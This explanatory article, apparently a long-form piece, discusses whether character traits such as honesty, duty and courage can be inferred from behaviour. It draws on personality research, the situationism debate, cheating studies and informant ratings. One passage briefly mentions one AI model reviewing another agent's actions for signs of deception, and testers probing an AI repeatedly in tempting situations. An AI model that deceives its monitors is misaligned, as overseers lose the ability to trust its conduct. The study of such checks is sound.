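# Can character be read from behaviour? How well people and AI systems infer values and trustworthiness from what they see

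## What does it mean to read character from behaviour?

Reading character from behaviour means using what someone visibly does to infer what they are like in general, such as whether they are honest or would keep a promise that had become hard to keep. People do this constantly, and they act on their conclusions when they choose a flatmate or lend money. According to *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder, psychologists studied the accuracy of such judgements from the 1930s to about 1955, then largely dropped the subject for thirty years. They had struggled with how anyone could tell a right judgement from a wrong one. The subject now also includes language models, the AI systems trained on text that power chatbots and AI agents, both as judges of people's character and as systems whose character people judge.

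Suppose a new colleague pays for lunch in cash, the waiter hands back too much change, and the colleague returns the excess. The colleague is the target, the person or AI system whose character is in question. The observer is whoever watches and draws a conclusion. The return of the money is a cue, a visible feature or act that the observer uses as evidence of a trait. A trait is a lasting disposition to act, feel and think in a certain way, and honesty is the obvious candidate here. A value is something that an agent cares about and that guides its choices, whether or not it says so. The colleague may value fairness to the waiter, or the observer's good opinion. Trustworthiness is the disposition to honour trust when breaking it would be advantageous. It differs from competence, since someone who often miscounts change may still be trusted not to steal from the office cash box.

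How much an observer learns from seeing a customer return excess change depends partly on how many other customers would do the same, which can vary from place to place. In *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli, 2013), diners in an Israeli restaurant were given 10 or 40 shekels too much, about 3 or 12 dollars, and 128 of 192 tables kept the money. *A field experiment on dishonesty* (Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek, 2021) repeated the experiment with 219 customers of two Czech restaurants, and 70% gave the money back.

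The Czech figures also show how much the circumstances matter. When the excess was small (20 crowns, under a euro), first-time and repeat customers returned it at nearly the same rate, 61% and 63%. When it was 100 crowns, 71% of first-time customers and all repeat customers returned it. The gap rests on a modest number of diners and fell just short of statistical significance in the fullest analysis, but a natural explanation is that regulars have to face the waiter again. Keeping the money isn't clear evidence of dishonesty either, because, as Azar and colleagues point out, some diners may not have noticed the excess.

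In a passage included in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, Immanuel Kant made a similar point with a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the fair price. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but an onlooker sees the same transaction whether he acts from duty or because fair prices are good for business.

### Honesty, duty and courage as testable traits

A definition of a trait is useful to an observer only if some possible behaviour would be evidence against a person having it. For this purpose, honesty means telling the truth when lying would benefit the person. Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2025) tested honesty this way in *Filling in the missing pieces*, giving 1,916 people two tasks in which they could earn money by being dishonest.

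Duty is the disposition to meet one's obligations when nobody is watching. Tax payments are rarely a good test of it, because people may pay only to avoid punishment. In *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) studied a local church tax in Germany that the authorities had historically not enforced at all, so they could attribute whatever people paid without enforcement to inner motivation.

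Courage is acting rightly despite danger. *Courage, Justice, and Practical Wisdom as Key Virtues* notes that someone who runs a risk without knowing it has not acted courageously. *Dual-process model of courage* also excludes someone who runs a risk mainly for fame or gain. The danger need not be physical. In *Personality processes of everyday moral courage* (2023), 678 people recorded 1,965 occasions on which they saw somebody break a norm, and they reported stepping in on 32% of them. The true share may be lower, because participants were describing their own behaviour.

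Each of these definitions involves doing something despite a reason not to: giving up money, meeting an obligation that could have been skipped, or facing danger. Without such a reason, people with and without the trait behave alike. A situation is diagnostic if the two groups would act differently in it, and character is hard to judge largely because such situations are rare in ordinary life.

One objection is that such definitions leave out motive. Many philosophers hold that an honest person tells the truth for the right reasons, and Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness* that if this view is right, no measure of behaviour alone can capture moral character. The objection is sound for a single act, but it weakens once an observer can see the same person in different circumstances, because different motives then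 lead to different conduct. Someone who follows rules to avoid punishment will cheat when there is no chance of being punished, while someone who cares about fairness mostly won't. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether anyone's conduct holds steady enough across such changes to count as a trait.

### From trait to judgement in four steps

Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model (1995) sets out four conditions for an observer to judge a trait accurately. The person being judged must do something relevant to the trait, and that behaviour must be available to the observer. The observer must then detect it and interpret it correctly, which Funder calls utilisation.

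Funder uses courage as an example. A person may be brave for years without anyone being able to tell, because nothing has called for bravery. Then a house catches fire and the person runs in to rescue the family inside, which is behaviour relevant to judging their courage. The behaviour is not available to an observer on the next street, and an observer outside the house who has just broken their glasses fails to detect it. An observer who sees everything may still mistake the rescue for recklessness.

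In the lunch example, the observer's judgment can fail at the same four points. The waiter may count correctly, so the colleague does nothing that bears on honesty. The colleague may discover the error later and walk back alone, where the observer can't see it. The observer may be looking at a phone. Or the observer may see the money go back and conclude that the colleague is honest, overlooking that the colleague eats there every week and may have another reason to return it.

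The steps form a chain, so strength at one cannot make up for failure at another. If, for example, each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Funder notes that attempts to improve people's judgement have traditionally addressed only utilisation, by teaching better reasoning. But even the most careful reasoner learns little about a fellow passenger on a bus, where almost everybody just sits, and much more about someone at a party, where sociable and shy people behave differently. Observers can also distort the evidence they see. A boss who explodes at bad news teaches employees to hide their mistakes, and then judges them only on what they don't hide.

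Honesty is hard to judge under this scheme. Sun and Schwitzgebel observe that to catch a lie, an observer must know the truth and know that the target is misrepresenting it, whereas a lack of compassion is harder to conceal. Utilisation is no easier. They cite a study of online workers who could donate a bonus payment or keep it. In that study, 47% of the workers gave financial need as their main reason for keeping the money, a choice researchers commonly read as selfish.

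### How to tell whether a judgement is right

Nobody can look up a person's true level of honesty, so some psychologists concluded that accuracy was not a proper subject of study. They argued that any check only compares one person's opinion with another's. Funder replies that a judgement of personality is like any other psychological test, and that researchers can check it against several imperfect sources to see whether they agree. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* takes the same approach, using three usual criteria: self-reports by the person being judged, agreement among other people, and that person's behaviour.

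Self-report is attractive because people know their own thoughts and have observed all their own behaviour, but they also have the most to gain from a flattering answer. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every prosocial characteristic the researchers asked about, including honesty and trustworthiness, except obeying the law. Researchers could still rank people by their self-ratings if everyone inflated them equally, but the prisoners' answers suggest that people with the least of a trait may inflate their ratings the most.

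Informants, people who know the target and report on their character, have less to protect. Combining several of their reports can offset individual biases. But observers can agree without being accurate, because they may share a mistake. Melinda Blackman and Funder showed this in a 1998 experiment, described in the W. W. Norton chapter, in which people watched between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation and then described one of the speakers. With longer viewing, the correlation among observers' descriptions barely changed, from .24 to .26, while their agreement with the speakers' self-descriptions rose from .21 to .27. Funder attributes this to shared stereotypes, which led the observers to agree before they had learned much about the speaker.

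Later conduct is the strongest yardstick, because a trait is by definition a disposition to act and observers usually want to know how the target will act next time. Unlike self-reports and friends' reports, conduct also doesn't depend on the target's vanity or the friends' loyalty. In *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors*, Bollich (2016) asked 216 students how often they did things like express gratitude or sympathy, asked 982 of their peers the same questions about them, and had the students wear a small audio recorder for several days. Students and peers agreed moderately well, but neither set of reports corresponded well with the recordings. Without the recordings, the agreement between students and peers would have suggested that their reports were moderately accurate.

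Conduct also has weaknesses as a yardstick. A few days of audio recordings may be too small a sample to measure someone's kindness, which could explain part of Bollich's result. The acts that are easiest to record, such as misreporting a coin flip for money in a laboratory, may reveal little about how people behave outside it, and people take care to hide the acts that matter most. So later conduct is the best test when there is plenty of it and it comes from situations in which people of different character would act differently.

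### What a correlation means in correct judgements

Researchers usually report accuracy as a correlation (r), which shows how closely two measures move together. It ranges from -1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means the measures have no linear relation, and a correlation of 1 means one can be predicted exactly from the other. In *Evaluating Assessment and Research*, another chapter of his W. W. Norton textbook, Funder explains a method that Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin devised in 1982 for turning a correlation into a hit rate.

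Take 200 targets, half of them honest and half dishonest, and an observer who labels 100 of them honest and 100 dishonest. Pure guessing gets 50 in every 100 right. With two equal groups like these, the hit rate is

hits per 100 = 50 + (100 × r) / 2

A correlation of .14 means about 57 correct in 100, and one of .39 means about 70. A correlation of .39 is near the top of the usual range in personality research, where few exceed .40.

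The formula suits traits that sort people into two types, but most traits come in degrees, and for those it overstates the observer's accuracy. *A quick, easy, and imperfect fix* recommends dividing r by three instead of two. The result is then the share of pairs that the observer ranks correctly, for example how often the person in a pair who seems more honest really is more honest. That share is about 55% for r = .14 and about 63% for r = .39.

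Even these figures make judgements of one particular person look more accurate than they are. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, divides people into low, medium and high thirds on each measure. At a correlation of .25, which is typical for conscientiousness and job performance, someone in the top third for conscientiousness has a 44% chance of being in the top third for performance, against 33% by luck. For someone in the middle third, the conscientiousness score is almost useless for predicting performance. Such a correlation is much more useful to an employer screening thousands of applicants than to someone deciding whether to trust one colleague.

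### Weighing a single cue

For the single case the right tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In odds form it reads

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the cue if the target has the trait, divided by its probability if the target lacks it. The odds before the observer sees the cue come from the base rate, which is how common the trait is among the people they are judging.

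Suppose 60 in 100 new colleagues are honest, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Honest people sometimes fail to notice excess change, so they return it 90% of the time. Dishonest people return it 60% of the time when a co-worker is sitting opposite. If a new colleague returns the change in that situation, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, the new odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the probability that the colleague is honest rises from 60% to 69%. Most people at the table would probably feel they had learned more than that.

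Suppose instead that the colleague is alone, with no prospect of discovery, and only 10% of dishonest people return the money in that situation. The ratio becomes 9, the odds 13.5 and the probability of honesty 93%. But if an observer sits down to watch, the colleague is back in the previous situation. At the other extreme, all the regulars in the Czech restaurants returned the 100 crowns. If both honest and dishonest regulars return the money, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing about their honesty.

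The base rate matters just as much. If only 10 in 100 colleagues were honest, the same unwatched return, with its ratio of 9, would raise the probability of honesty to only 50%. People go wrong by confusing the probability of the evidence given the trait with the probability of the trait given the evidence. The W. W. Norton chapter on evaluating research borrows an example to show the difference. A person whose head a shark has bitten off is certainly dead, but very few dead people died that way. Similarly, even if nearly all honest people return the change, many of those who return it may not be honest.

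### People and AI systems on both sides

This reasoning applies whether the observer and the target are people or AI systems, which gives four cases. A person may judge another person, which is by far the longest-studied case. An AI system may judge a person, for example by rating a job applicant from a recorded interview. A person may judge an AI system, as users do when they decide whether to believe a chatbot. And one AI system may judge another, as when a model reviews an agent's actions for signs of deception.

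Of the four steps, a new kind of observer affects detection and utilisation. A language model can read every line of a long record without tiring, but can still misread it. A new kind of target affects relevance and availability. Testers can put the same AI system into the same tempting situation hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a colleague, although it is harder to tell what such tests reveal about its values. The definitions of honesty and duty still apply, since they concern how the target acts when lying would benefit it or when nobody is watching, and make no assumption about whether it feels anything.

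## Are honesty, duty and courage stable enough to be read?

Observers can read honesty as a trait only if people who are honest on one occasion tend to be honest on others. Otherwise, seeing a colleague return excess change at lunch would not help predict whether the colleague will cheat on a tax return. Psychologists have tested for this consistency since the 1920s, often by giving people one chance to cheat and then another.

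### Hartshorne and May's cheating tests

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested children to find out whether honesty is a general trait. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reports the results of their project, the Character Education Inquiry at Columbia University's Teachers College. The number of children tested is usually given as about 11,000. *The Adaptive Liar* (Garcia-Rada, Mann and colleagues, 2018) gives about 1,100, which is probably a misprint.

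The tests took place at school, at home and at parties, and gave the children chances to copy, steal, lie, fake results and peep. In one kind, pupils handed in a written test and the researchers secretly copied it before the pupils marked their own work with an answer key. Comparing the two versions showed which answers a pupil had changed. In another, children had to shut their eyes and put pencil marks inside small circles. Hardly anyone can do this well without looking, so a high score meant the child had peeped.

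Garcia-Rada and colleagues recount that children behaved fairly consistently when they repeated a test in the same situation. The correlation between different tests was low, and later accounts usually put the average at about .23. Under the hit-rate formula for two equal groups, knowing whether a child had cheated on one test would let someone guess the result of another correctly about 62 times in 100. Hartshorne and May concluded that deceit was specific to particular situations, a view psychologists came to call the doctrine of specificity. But the two researchers also found higher correlations between tests with similar motives or settings.

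Supervision made a difference too. *Time* magazine reported on May's tests of 245 children at a Manhattan public school. When teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible, 3% of the children still cheated. The other 97% did not, but their behaviour under such close supervision was not evidence of whether they would cheat with less of it.

### The situationist argument

Forty years later the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed this and similar evidence in his book *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He noted that correlations between measures of a trait and behaviour in a particular situation were seldom much above .30. Many of his colleagues concluded that situations govern behaviour and that broad traits are largely an illusion, a position called situationism. In 1973 Mischel complained that readers had misunderstood him and said he had never meant to deny consistency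 or individual differences.

Around the turn of the century, the philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman used situationism to criticise Aristotle's ethics, in which good character is firm and hard to change. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) gives the example of Jim, whom people believe to be courageous. They expect him to do his duty on a foundering ship, though nobody has seen him in a shipwreck. Doris argued that such predictions are much less reliable than people suppose.

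Doris's argument depends on a distinction between stability and consistency. A trait is stable if a person shows it repeatedly in the same kind of situation, and consistent if they show it across widely different situations. Someone who always eats moderately in restaurants has a stable habit. To be fully temperate, they would also have to eat moderately at home and drink moderately with friends. Doris accepts that people have stable "local" traits, some very narrow, but he denies that most people have consistent, or "robust", ones.

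The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out the argument. If most people had the traditional virtues, well-designed experiments would find most people behaving virtuously across varied situations. Experiments do not find this, so most people lack the traditional virtues. The same reasoning implies that most people lack the traditional vices, since most people do not behave consistently badly either.

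The evidence came mainly from experiments on helping. In a 1972 study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a passer-by pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. John Darley and Daniel Batson found that 63% of unhurried passers-by helped a person in apparent distress, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin had participants hear a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, but only 7% did so when a stranger in the room did nothing.

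### Does the argument hold?

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Moral Psychology* (2006) notes that the dime study had replication problems, although other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. But it adds that a wide range of research supports the general finding that small features of a situation can change behaviour a great deal, and that most participants in the dispute accept this finding.

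The larger difficulty is that this finding does not show that individuals are inconsistent. The experiments compared different groups of people rather than following the same people across situations. Suppose that three people help 8, 5 and 2 times out of 10 when they have time, and 6, 3 and 0 times when they are in a hurry. Hurrying cuts their total help by 40%, but their ranking is unchanged and the correlation between the two situations is exactly 1. A situation can therefore strongly affect behaviour even when differences between people are perfectly stable. To find out whether such stable differences exist, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly, as Hartshorne and May did.

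Strong situations still cause trouble for observers. If nearly every caller who finds a dime helps and nearly every other caller walks on, then behaviour in either situation reveals little about character. Someone who sees a single caller will probably still credit or blame that person's character for behaviour that depended on finding a dime.

Doris and Harman also generalised from compassion to the other virtues, because psychologists had studied helping far more than any other moral behaviour. They expected later work on the other virtues to give the same result, and researchers have since been able to test that for honesty, at least.

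Some defenders of virtue reply that the participants were responding sensibly to their circumstances. Darley and Batson's hurried passers-by had agreed to give a talk and were on their way to it, so they may have put that promise first. This is plausible for some of them, although others did not notice the victim at all. The reply does not explain the results of the dime study, because nobody would offer an empty coin slot as a reason for not helping.

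Many Aristotelians accept the conclusion. Aristotle thought that virtue was rare, so experiments in which most people fall short do not refute him. This defence may save the ethical theory, but it does not help an observer, who has to pick out the few virtuous people among many who are not.

In the abstract of a 1999 paper, Harman wrote that people's ordinary moral thinking often involves the "fundamental attribution error", explaining conduct by character while ignoring the situation. He added that there is "no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense". Clarke replied in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that there are good reasons to doubt that the error pervades everyday judgements, and that the laboratory results have other possible explanations. Harman softened his position in 2009, writing that he did not think social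 psychology had shown that there are no character traits.

Almost everyone in the debate now accepts that people differ in their dispositions, but they disagree about how broad those dispositions are. Breadth matters most to an observer, because a narrow disposition seen in one setting may not predict behaviour in another. Doris warns that people usually see even their close friends on a limited number and range of occasions. A colleague may seem dependable because the same few situations come up at the office every week, in which case the observer has learned little about how the colleague behaves elsewhere.

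### Why one act predicts poorly and many predict well

Each test is a single sample of a child's behaviour, so a correlation of .23 between two tests is weaker evidence against a trait of honesty than it may seem. A child may cheat at arithmetic because of a bad week, or not cheat because a neighbour is looking. In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that the average of many measurements is more stable than any one of them, because such accidents tend to cancel out while what the measurements have in common remains.

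The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the size of the effect. If k tests correlate with one another at r on average, then

reliability of the total = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between total scores on these tests and on another set of k similar tests. For nine tests with r = .23, it is (9 × .23) / (1 + 8 × .23) = 2.07 / 2.84, or about .73. With four tests it would be .54, and reaching .90 would take about thirty. Hartshorne and May's low correlation is therefore compatible with a general tendency to cheat that nine tests measure fairly well.

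The formula assumes that the tests are comparable and share nothing except the trait. Nine arithmetic tests in the same classroom would give a reliable total, but that total might measure only a child's readiness to cheat at arithmetic in that classroom.

Aggregation also helps less with predicting one particular act. On the same assumptions, the total of nine tests correlates only about .41 with a single new test, and no number of tests could raise that above .48, the square root of .23. An observer would be correct about 62 times in 100 after one test and about 70 after nine, with a ceiling of about 74. Doris is therefore right that we can't confidently predict what someone will do in one new situation from their character, but his opponents are right that we can predict well how they will behave on the whole, which is often what a prospective flatmate wants to know.

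In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed Hartshorne and May's data and found that a single underlying component accounted for more than a third of the variation in cheating, which he took as support for a general trait. His result is not fully independent of theirs, because in any set of six tests that all correlate at .23, the largest component accounts for 36% of the variation. Burton saw a general trait in a level of consistency that Hartshorne and May had considered low.

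### Traits as distributions, and traits that are partly good

Whole trait theory, which the psychologist William Fleeson developed with Eranda Jayawickreme, defines traits in a way that allows for inconsistency. The descriptive part of a trait is the distribution of a person's acts over time. Researchers measure it by asking people several times a day, for a week or more, how they have just been behaving. A person's behaviour varies a great deal from hour to hour, but its average is stable and differs from other people's. The explanatory part covers the goals and beliefs behind the variation. For example, a usually truthful person may shade the truth to avoid disapproval.

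On this view, an honest person tells the truth more often than others do when lying would benefit them. Suppose Anna does so 95% of the time and Ben 80%. If an observer hears one of them tell the truth in such a situation, the likelihood ratio favouring Anna is .95 / .80, or about 1.2, which is very weak evidence. If the observer catches one of them in a lie, the ratio favouring Ben is .20 / .05, or 4. A single lie is therefore much stronger evidence than a single truth, though it is not conclusive, because Anna sometimes lies too.

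But an average can leave out what matters most. If a treasurer handles the accounts correctly on 999 days and empties them on the thousandth, the distribution of their acts is still almost entirely honest. Fleeson's definition suits everyday conduct better than rare occasions when the stakes are far higher than usual.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda watched children at a summer camp and recorded how each one reacted in particular situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. A child's aggression changed from one situation to the next, but the pattern of changes was characteristic of that child. One might lash out when teased, while another let it pass. These "if-then" patterns are stable, but an observer can learn them only by seeing the child in each relevant situation. The situations also have to be alike from the person's point of view. A man who hears criticism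 at the bowling alley and at the office may react defensively in both, although the two places have little in common to anyone watching.

Christian Miller, a philosopher at Wake Forest University, accepts that most people have broad traits but thinks few of these qualify as virtues or vices. He calls the rest mixed traits, because they combine good dispositions with bad ones. Someone might believe that cheating is wrong and want to think well of themselves, but also want to gain from cheating when nobody will know. They would cheat sometimes and in moderation, and anyone who understood these motives could predict their behaviour quite well.

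Research on cheating partly supports Miller. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, note that most people appear willing to cheat only a little, arguably to protect their self-image, though some never lie and others lie as much as they can. But Caliari and Soraperra (2025), in *Dishonesty*, found that half of their participants sought out opportunities to cheat and used them, while another 40% did not seek them out and stayed honest when they met one. If most people fall into these two groups, honesty is less mixed than Miller thinks, at least in the laboratory.

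### The same people, up to three years apart

The best recent test of consistency is *Cheat, cheat, repeat* by Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025). They gave 1,916 people from varied backgrounds three chances to lie for gain, up to three years apart. They used a different task each time and varied the size and kind of reward, so that a lie could earn participants money or spare them tedious work.

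All three tasks had the same basic structure. Participants could gain by giving a certain answer, and they knew that the researchers had no way of finding out whether it was true. A typical task of this kind asks people to roll a die in private and pays them if they report a four. Because an honest person may really roll a four, no individual answer proves a lie. Heck and colleagues explain how to estimate the share of people prepared to lie, d, when the chance of an honest win is p:

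share claiming a win = d + (1 − d) × p

If the chance of winning honestly is 25% and half of the participants claim to have won, then d is one third.

The same luck makes people look less consistent than they are. Suppose one third of participants always lie and the rest never do. If the chance of an honest win is 25%, half of all participants will claim a win on each occasion and 37.5% will claim one on both. The correlation between the claims is then only .5, even though nobody's behaviour changed. With a coin toss, where the chance of an honest win is 50%, it would be .25. Thielmann and colleagues therefore developed a new statistical model that estimates consistency after removing the effect of luck.

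They found strong consistency in most cases. People who lied on one occasion were likely to lie on the others, even when the reward had changed. Participants' scores on two questionnaire scales also predicted how dishonest they were and how consistently. The honesty-humility scale covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed, while the "Dark Factor" is a general tendency to put one's own benefit above other people's welfare. Heck and colleagues had already found the link with honesty-humility by pooling 5,002 responses from 16 studies. Higher scorers had markedly lower odds of lying (an odds ratio of 0.53).

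Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck's study of dishonesty for money, published in the same year, also had 1,916 participants. The two papers are probably based on the same people, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

The result seems to contradict Hartshorne and May's because the two studies tested different things. Isabel Thielmann, in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), explains that earlier research had compared dishonesty across very different situations, whereas her team kept the structure of the situations constant. A child may copy from a neighbour to please a parent, but stealing at a party carries a different risk and satisfies a different desire. If a child does the first and not the second, the reason may be that the temptations differ, so the behaviour is weak evidence about whether the child's honesty is stable. When the temptation is the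 same, differences in behaviour mostly reflect differences between people. Hartshorne and May's own finding of higher correlations between similar tests supports this explanation.

Doris always allowed that people behave stably in similar situations, so he could accept much of this. But he also wrote that even seemingly insignificant variations in a situation can bring out different dispositions. Thielmann and colleagues found that most of the consistency remained when they changed the task and the reward and let up to three years pass. That is hard to reconcile with traits as narrow as being helpful after finding a dime. The results do not show that someone who lies about a die roll will also lie to a spouse, and Thielmann warns against generalising too much from one situation to another.

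Some evidence suggests that dishonesty does divide along such lines. Garcia-Rada and colleagues asked 1,079 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States how likely they were to commit 56 dishonest acts in eight areas of life, including work, friendship, romantic relationships and dealings with government. Answers clustered by area, so someone who said they would lie on a CV was more likely to say they would be dishonest in other ways at work than at home. People's predictions of their own behaviour are weaker evidence than observations of it, but the pattern fits both the 1928 and the 2025 results. A colleague who pockets excess change is a poor choice to look after the office cash box, though it is much harder to infer whether they are faithful in marriage.

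### Honesty is easier to measure than goodness

People often want to go further and conclude that someone is a good person. Sun and Schwitzgebel list four requirements for any measure of overall moral goodness. There must be general facts about how good a person is, and the measure must correctly identify which characteristics are good, give each the right weight, and apply clearly and consistently to different people and at different times.

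Each requirement is hard to meet. Cultures may reasonably differ about how much a person owes to neighbours and relatives, and how good or bad an act is can depend on details that an outsider doesn't know. If researchers ask judges to rate how moral someone is by their own standards, two judges may be rating different things, but fixing a list of good behaviours in advance imposes the researchers' own morality on everyone. Sun and Schwitzgebel regard weighting as a major difficulty for both methods, because there is no common scale for comparing, say, loyalty with fairness.

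They also ask whether overall goodness is a disposition at all. It may be more like socioeconomic status, which summarises a person's income, education and occupation without causing any of them. If so, the parts of goodness need not go together, and someone's honesty would be no evidence of their compassion. Doris similarly argues that the same person often has both good and bad dispositions.

For single traits such as honesty and compassion, Sun and Schwitzgebel find the obstacles serious but less severe. The weighting problem shrinks most, since nobody measuring honesty has to decide how many kind acts make up for a lie. Some of it remains, because honesty rules out stealing and breaking promises as well as lying, and a person may do one and not the others. People also agree more about what honesty requires than about what makes a good life, though they still argue over white lies. How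 a lie should be judged still depends on the circumstances, such as whether it was told to protect a friend from a violent partner.

### How little is known about duty and courage

Even honesty became a major subject of research only recently. According to Wake Forest University's *Expanding the science of honesty* (2023), academic researchers were neglecting it when the three-year project on honesty that Miller directed began in 2020. The project found that people ranked honesty first among 60 characteristics that they liked, respected and wanted to know about in others. Duty and courage have no research comparable to the 1928 tests or to Thielmann and colleagues' study.

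Conscientiousness is the standard personality trait closest to duty, and questionnaires measure it with items on topics such as orderliness and civic obligations. Heck and colleagues found no association between conscientiousness and cheating in their pooled data, so an observer should not infer honesty from punctuality and tidiness. The finding is weaker evidence about duty, because people may not think of reporting a die roll as an obligation. The German church tax study did measure whether people met an obligation without enforcement, but it covered only one. Someone who pays a church tax may still neglect an elderly parent.

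Duty can also conflict with other virtues, which makes conduct harder to interpret. In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, 65% of participants followed an experimenter's orders to the end and gave what they believed were lethal electric shocks to a screaming victim. Situationists cite this as evidence that most people lack compassion. Some philosophers reply that the participants may have had compassion but mistakenly put obedience first. If so, they were doing what they took to be their duty.

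Courage is even harder to test repeatedly, because researchers cannot keep putting people in danger. Richard Philpot and colleagues partly avoided this problem in 2019 by studying security-camera footage of 219 violent or aggressive incidents in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, which is much more encouraging than the laboratory results. But on average, fewer than 4 of about 16 bystanders intervened. The footage also covers separate incidents, so it cannot show whether the people who intervened would do so again. The diary study of everyday moral courage followed the same people over several occasions, but it relied on self-reports.

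## How well do people who know someone judge their character?

Friends, relatives and colleagues have usually known a person for months or years, so they have had more chances than anyone else to see how that person behaves. They have also seen the person in different settings. If a man's sister, who knows him at home, and his colleague, who knows him at work, both describe him as fair, he probably behaves fairly in both places. Psychologists therefore treat agreement among acquaintances as evidence that a trait exists and that other people can see it.

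### Agreement on six moral traits

Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014), in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, looked for such agreement with 173 targets, 73 students and 100 residents of the Winston-Salem area in North Carolina. The targets rated themselves on 41 statements, such as "Tells the truth" and "Rarely overindulges". They also named friends, relatives and co-workers, 493 of whom, typically two per target, rated them on the same statements. The statements covered six traits, including two broad ones, general morality and moral concern (trying to do the right thing).

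The table gives the correlation between a target's self-rating and the rating of one randomly chosen informant, and between two randomly chosen informants.

| Trait | Target and informant | Two informants |
|---|---|---|
| Overall moral character | .36 | .24 |
| Temperance | .42 | .35 |
| Fairness | .30 | .20 |
| Moral concern | .28 | .21 |
| General morality | .26 | .15 |
| Honesty | .20 | .09 |
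| Compassion | .15 | .22 |

These correlations are modest. Under the rule of dividing r by three, two informants comparing the same pair of targets would agree on which was more temperate about 62% of the time and on which was more honest about 53% of the time. The correlation for honesty was not statistically significant.

Helzer and colleagues also checked whether targets and informants agreed on the target's relative strengths and weaknesses, for example that someone is more compassionate than temperate. Agreement was much higher here, at .73, but people in general scored higher on compassion than on temperance, so an informant could get most of this right by describing the average person. After the researchers subtracted the average profile, agreement fell to .32.

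### Why honesty is hard to see

Friends can easily see how much someone drinks, but noticing a lie requires knowing the truth, as Sun and Schwitzgebel pointed out. If a colleague blames a late report on a client, only someone who has spoken to the client can tell whether that is true. Everyone else goes on thinking of the colleague as honest. Most acquaintances of a successful liar therefore have the same evidence they would have about an honest person, and the few who catch a lie will disagree with the rest about how honest the liar is.

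Helzer and colleagues offer the broader explanation that moral traits are partly internal and highly desirable. Someone who volunteers to help a co-worker may be compassionate or may want to impress the boss, whereas a talkative person is talkative whatever the reason. Five graduate students rated each of the 41 statements for how desirable it was and how far they would judge it from visible behaviour. Informants agreed less on the more desirable statements (a correlation of -.24) and more on the more observable ones (.28). The most observable statements were also the least desirable, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters.

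Poor measurement explains little of the low agreement between informants on honesty. Informants' ratings were satisfactorily consistent across the statements about honesty, with a reliability of .73, although targets' ratings of themselves were less so, at .52. Correcting for the unreliability in informants' ratings would raise their agreement only from .09 to about .12.

### Can acquaintances agree without having seen anything?

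In Blackman and Funder's experiment, people who watched the same videotape agreed largely because they shared stereotypes. Acquaintances might also agree because they share a stereotype, such as that cheerful people are honest. Helzer and colleagues reply that people rely less on stereotypes as they get to know someone. The person being judged knows himself well, so shared stereotypes should have made two informants agree more with each other than with that person, and the opposite happened. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that informants formed their own opinions. An informant who had accepted the person's account of himself would also agree with him more than with other informants.

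Helzer and colleagues also consider whether informants were repeating what targets had told them. If so, they argue, agreement should have been highest on the most desirable traits, because people have most reason to advertise those, but it was lowest on those traits. However, nearly everyone is rated highly on very desirable traits, which weakens this argument. Informants' ratings of general morality averaged 4.56 out of 5, which leaves few differences between targets to agree about and could hide the effect of boasting.

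The researchers have better evidence against a halo effect, in which informants who like the target rate everything about them highly. Informants said how much they liked the target and enjoyed the target's company. When the researchers controlled for these answers, agreement between target and informant stayed at .36, and agreement between informants rose slightly, from .24 to .28. For honesty, it rose from .09 to .14. This suggests that differences in how much informants liked the target had, if anything, obscured what they knew.

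Agreement could also come from friends being alike. If people choose friends who resemble them, and then assume that those friends share their standards, two very honest friends will rate each other as very honest without having observed much. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* (Cohen, Panter and colleagues, 2013) tested this by surveying pairs of people who knew each other well. The researchers asked about honesty-humility and guilt proneness, which is how readily someone feels guilty about doing wrong. People did project their own level of morality onto the other person, but agreement was still moderately high after the researchers controlled for projection and real similarity. People with low scores, whether from themselves or from the other person, were also more prone to delinquency, unethical decisions and misconduct at work.

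This result is more encouraging than Helzer and colleagues' .09, probably because honesty-humility covers much more than telling the truth. Helzer and colleagues mention earlier research in which people agreed well on a target's fairness, modesty and lack of greed but much less on sincerity. A friend who has never caught someone in a lie can still learn something about their honesty-humility by seeing whether they show off or take the largest share.

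### Shared character, identity and reputation

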